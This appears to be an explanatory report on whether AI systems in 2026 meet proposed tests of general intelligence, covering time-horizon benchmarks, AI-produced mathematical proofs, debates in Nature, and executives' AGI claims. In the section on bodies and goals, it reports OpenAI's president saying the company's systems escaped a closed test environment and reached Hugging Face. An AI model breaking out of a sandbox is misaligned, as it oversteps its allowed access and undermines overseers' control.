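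METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks take people longer than that. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, it needs enough tasks on both sides of that point. Suppose only ten tasks, each taking people about 20 hours, determined the result. With β at 0.6, a model that solved five would have a horizon of 20 hours, and solving two more by luck would raise it to about 53 hours.

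An hour of human work means something on its own, unlike a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but how much gets done in that hour depends on the person. In its original 2025 paper, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as its maintainers did. METR's time horizon is closer to what a skilled newcomer can do in the time than to what an experienced employee can.

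METR's results also may not apply to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety applied the same analysis to the Remote Labor Index and found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. On *OSWorld 2.0*, by contrast, the completion rate fell almost to zero on the longest workflows. Length probably matters most when each step depends on the previous ones, and less when a project takes a person a long time because drawing by hand is slow. METR's series is strong evidence of progress in programming and related work, but it is not a general measure of how much work a machine can do.

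### Open problems in mathematics

Research is harder to test than office work because there is no known answer to compare against. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a proof can be checked even if nobody knew the result beforehand. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose answers are already known. The more interesting claims in 2026 were about problems no person had solved.

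On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The paper presents a proof that it can. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and The Week's *Proof* reports that this took a swarm of 10,000 agents 88 hours, equivalent to about a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent.

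Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Much of the confidence in the result rests on Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof once somebody has translated it into code. It can't verify whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem mathematicians meant, or whether the code matches the argument in an accompanying paper.

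Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's code and its written proof differ. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but the written proof needs to be checked separately.

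How independently the machine found the proof is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem for months with an OpenAI model, and said that the new proof drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that rumours to this effect were circulating before the announcement. The dispute matters for judging the machine, because completing someone else's approach is easier than finding one, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

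On the day Hansen's study appeared, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. At a Royal Society meeting later that month, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers people could barely follow. The count measures output, and it will take much longer to learn how many of the results are correct and important.

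In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code corresponds to the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to understand fully the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. The physicist Edward Witten called the result a very important milestone, and said that it built on Tadeusz Balaban's techniques from the 1980s and that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

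Witten's remark suggests that the machine mainly contributed an enormous amount of expert labour rather than a new idea. The same may be partly true of the proof Alpöge announced on 20 November of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* describes how he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet explain. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, but nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the code accurately states the hypothesis.

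The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that mathematicians clearly have to separate having a proof from understanding it. This distinction is crucial for Deutsch, who defines general intelligence by the ability to create new explanations. A proof that nobody can explain may still contain an explanation, but people have to find it before they can credit the machine with creating it.

### Research without a set question

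Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely, and the machines could use Lean to detect invalid arguments. Most researchers have neither advantage, and must decide what to measure, notice when a result is an accident, and judge which results are worth reporting.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two AI papers that had not been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

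Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. The agents' failure is still informative because the engineering was not the obstacle. It fits the pattern in *OSWorld 2.0*, where systems carried out individual actions well but lost track of what the whole task required. The result predates Astra, so it may already be out of date.

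### From tasks to whole jobs

All these tests leave out physical work. Half of a housekeeping cleaner's or a roofer's job can't be supplied as input files, so a perfect score on all of the tests would still leave a large share of Nilsson's jobs untested. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues included an occupation if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital, so up to 40 per cent of the job may lie outside the test.

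The samples also omit much of what office workers do. GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on communication between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, customer service and work whose success takes months to judge. Both give the model a full description of what the client wants, whereas an employee often has to find that out. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the GDPval tasks, the models did worse.

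In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of finished releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. The time needed to decide what to build, test it and fit it into an existing product could explain the gap between coding and releases. For example, if writing code were 36 per cent of the work of producing a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the release would take 77 per cent of the original time and output would rise by 30 per cent. The study's figures don't prove that this is the reason.

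The effect on firms has been smaller still. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives reported almost no net change in employment over three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

This is weak evidence about what the machines can do. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change their procedures and habits first. A firm may also use a machine without giving it anyone's job. Davis, who co-wrote the 2015 article that discussed Cyc, argues in a paper for the OECD that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. A bank that lets customers photograph their cheques no longer needs a clerk to type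 in the amounts, but its software could not do most of a clerk's other duties.

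## Whether current systems meet the proposed criteria

Most people who design tests of general intelligence are reluctant to say that any machine has it, but Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, is an invited comment for *Nature* by two philosophers, a machine-learning researcher and a linguist. They write that "the machines Turing envisioned 75 years ago have finally arrived" (quoted in Daily Nous).

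### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for sufficient breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth within them. They don't specify how much is sufficient because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. In their view, we can recognise clear cases without a sharp boundary, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

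Much of the argument consists of removing requirements. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they reject four:

- Perfection, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- Universality, because nobody can do every cognitive task.
- Similarity to humans, because the human brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence, because people have general intelligence without surpassing people.

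The argument depends most on rejecting universality. If people can be generally intelligent despite each being very bad at something, a model can be too. But the models' gaps differ in kind from people's. Someone who knows no chemistry can usually learn some, while the models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not store any lasting memories.

David Duffy, replying on Daily Nous, compares this gap to Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, and doubts that such a deficit rules out general intelligence. The case of Henry Molaison supports him. After brain surgery in 1953, Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still had an above-average IQ, and few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. He had lost much of his ability to learn, though, and could not live independently. If general intelligence includes learning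 new tasks, the gap matters even if it isn't disqualifying.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because hardly any person reaches it. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which came after the article, may count toward the third level, depending on how much new insight mathematicians find in them.

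Chen and colleagues also disagree with Chollet about learning. They grant that children need far fewer examples than language models do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the one who needed only a year to do better, and Chollet's definition is about that difference in the ability to learn.

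### What else could explain the answers

Chen and colleagues point out that we judge whether other people understand by their conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and argue that machines should be judged the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies on Daily Nous that judging understanding from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people were making convincing imitations.

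A similar reply in Tech Policy Press accuses the AI industry of designing systems to show the signs of thought and using language "to forge the evidence".

How much a right answer shows about ability can depend heavily on the chance that the pupil had already seen it. Suppose an examiner thinks a pupil is equally likely to be able or weak. An able pupil would get a hard question right 80 per cent of the time. A weak pupil would do equally well if he had seen the answer beforehand, and would otherwise always fail. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a weak pupil had seen the answer, the examiner can be 99 per cent sure after a right answer that the pupil is able. If the chance is 50 per cent, she can be only 67 per cent sure.

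Language models are trained on much of what people have published, so they may have already seen the answers to well-known exam questions. This is a good reason to discount some of the evidence that they reach the expert level, and to test them on new questions, which mostly avoid the problem. A model cannot have seen the solution to an unsolved problem, although it may have been trained on similar ones.

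Maudlin does not think new questions would be enough. He argues that a large enough table of stored replies could produce any output without intelligence, so output alone can never prove intelligence. The usual objection is that the table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin responds that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, and cites language models as an example. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

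In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) treats the difference in origin between humans and language models as decisive. Vannacci argues that our concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and that we have no alternative explanation for how they think. We do have one for language models, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci considers that explanation sufficient, so establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

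Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but no computer could meet this standard, because a program and its inputs always account for the output. A complete theory of the brain would disqualify people too. The mistake is to assume that a mechanical explanation rules out one in terms of reasoning or calculation. Electronics fully explains the figures on a calculator's display, but the calculator has still added the numbers. Similarly, "it predicts tokens" describes a language model's output but leaves open whether the model has to reason to produce it.

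### Parrots

The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. They meant that a model strings pieces of language together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning.

In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller had made a similar argument with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

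Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, how to fend off a bear with sticks, and got useless answers. Current models give sensible advice. Bender could reply that these models were trained on more text about bears and still don't know what a bear is. If so, a model can give useful answers without understanding in her sense, and we can't predict what it will fail to do from its lack of that understanding.

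Chen and colleagues address a more testable claim, that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell looked for such failures with letter puzzles. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. They also set puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. If the new order begins *x y l k w b f*, then *lkwb* should change to *lkwf*. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse, which suggests that some of the models' success had come from familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

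Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models struggled to count places in an unfamiliar alphabet rather than to reason by analogy, since GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could run code. More recent systems have also done well on private games they had not seen. The claim that language models must fail on new problems is therefore false. Lewis and Mitchell's method is still useful for showing how much of a score comes from familiarity.

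Mitchell also doubts the idea behind many claims about AGI, that intelligence is a quantity that grows with computing power. In her 2024 article in *Science*, she contrasted it with a view common among people who study minds, that human intelligence is a mixture of general and specialised abilities suited to the lives people lead. If that view is right, a machine can overtake people at one ability after another without coming to resemble them. Chen and colleagues could accept this, since they don't require similarity to humans. Bender disagrees with them more fundamentally, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss AGI as hype.

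### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that general intelligence needs a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body and acted through it for most of his adult life, with technological help. Hawking's case shows that someone can lose most movement without losing intelligence, but not that anything could become intelligent without ever moving. Language models are better evidence on that question because they became good at law and mathematics without a body.

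Daniel Story, another philosopher who replied, noticed a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but they accuse critics of bias toward humans for mentioning one human ability, control of movement. They could avoid this inconsistency by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did at Google DeepMind. Their conclusion would then be easier to defend, but the definition would exclude making breakfast in a stranger's kitchen, which requires considerable perception and planning.

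Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence. Conner was shocked at how brief this answer was. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively.

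The oracle is a better example than Conner allows. Someone could ask it what to do next, do that, report the result and ask again. An oracle that always answered well would then be pursuing goals through its questioner, and a harness that automatically repeats the question removes the need for a person. If a system loses its way in a long task, it is probably because its answers aren't good enough.

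The evidence since February also favours Chen and colleagues. ARC Prize counts goal-setting among the four abilities that its third benchmark tests, and GPT-6 Astra did well on that benchmark. In a Stratechery interview about Astra and alignment, OpenAI president Greg Brockman acknowledged that the company's systems had done "very creative things" to get out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases the goals served a task somebody had set, so neither shows a machine choosing what to care about, which Deutsch also requires.

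### "AGI has arrived"

Company executives reached the same conclusion as Chen and colleagues but gave much less argument for it. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there". In the Stratechery interview, before OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, he said that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, though he called AGI "this blurry thing". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's remarks at the launch as a claim about when a historical period began, not that Astra had passed a test.

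Brockman went further on his own behalf. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require continual learning. Brockman replied that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in written notes is a detail. He is right if notes work as well as parameters. But the difference matters as long as notes convey facts better than they convey skills, because a system that relies on notes will then improve at a job more slowly than a person would.

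Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised many more of them in the same post. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given none and that the post was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

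### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus had offered a definite standard of his own. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed a bet at ten to one on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film and explain its plot, characters and conflicts.
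2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
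9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus estimated in September 2026 that Astra might meet one or two of these criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026). The obvious candidates are the video games and the proofs. His estimate isn't a test result, and he is a party to the bet.

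Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work. A system that completed the other seven would still need at least one of these to pass, and almost no human could do that. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence, as the AGI Society says, but a system could fail and still be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person.

### The tests side by side

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. Its list includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and established benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. A language model's test scores provide little evidence of how it would perform on any of these.

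The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for the imitation game. It did the same for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers can't account for by its design. Vannacci sets a very similar test but thinks language models fail it. The verdicts differ because "account for" can mean two things. Token prediction accounts in general terms for everything a model writes, but the model's makers can explain hardly any of it in detail. That includes the dull parts, so a lack of explanation is a poor sign of creativity.

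The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

| Criterion | State in autumn 2026 | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, in a short typed game | Met by earlier models | Jones and Bergen |
| Breadth and depth, with no exact threshold | Met | Chen and colleagues |
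| Breadth, as full marks on ten abilities | Unmet by GPT-5; newer models unscored | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Breadth, as beating the median adult on ten faculties | Untested | Burnell and colleagues |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | Met in simple games; untested in open-ended settings | ARC Prize |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Bauschard |
| New explanations, such as a theory of quantum gravity | Unmet | Deutsch's criterion; no system has produced one |
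| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Unmet | Marcus, in Diario TI |

This table lists three different verdicts on breadth alone, and the disagreement is mostly about what to require. AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

Some people think the question is a bad one. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to it more than to the answer that Chen and colleagues give, and criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes a proposal in *Science* to stop asking whether machines match humans and to ask, among other things, whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. This would be more useful to someone choosing a system for a hospital, but it wouldn't show whether machines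 have come closer to what Turing hoped for.

### When critics raise the standard

Critics of AI are often accused of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The usual example is chess, which had been seen as a sign of thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess suddenly mattered less once Deep Blue had won.

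A critic can have good reasons for changing a standard. The change is more likely to be justified if the critic stated the new criterion before the machine met the old one, or if someone has shown that a machine can pass the old test without the ability it was meant to detect.

It was justified to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, so winning at chess did not show the general intelligence Hofstadter expected. McCarthy had also said in 1996, before the match, that common sense was the hardest part.

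Critics who disregard short, casual versions of the imitation game are not being evasive. Hayes and Ford rejected the game in 1995, long before any program did well under serious conditions, and ELIZA later came close to Turing's 30 per cent with a few hand-written rules.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss. ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but nobody has shown that a system can win the private games efficiently without being able to learn unfamiliar rules. The score alone does not justify regarding such games as a serious test in March and as irrelevant in September.

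Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the standard. Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus judged it by his own ten tasks, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The order of events weakens the accusation, since Marcus published the tasks almost a year before that definition and well before Astra. But he did choose the harder of two standards he had endorsed, and Astra had no published score on the easier one.

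Marcus also praised Astra. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the system builds symbolic models of the world, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. However, Astra's success also counts against anyone who thought a system based on a language model could not learn to build them.

### When developers lower it

The opposite charge is that companies lower the standard until their products meet it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some critics think technology companies like the term AGI because it is so poorly defined that they can easily claim great progress.

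In 2023, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably competitively, and expected it within five years, according to HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI." *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he qualified this by saying Fridman had not required the company to last for ever. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had also called the term effectively meaningless before his post in September.

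Lowering a standard can be justified too, if the old one included something that general intelligence doesn't require. Chen and colleagues argue for dropping perfection and profitability on these grounds, since many intelligent people are neither perfect nor profitable. But they published their criterion after the models had met it, so it lacks the credibility of a successful prediction. Huang gave no reason for any of his changes.

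In the Stratechery interview, Brockman judged Astra by what most people would count as AGI rather than by OpenAI's own written definition, which dates from 2018. Yet earlier in the interview he had praised Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a definite test.
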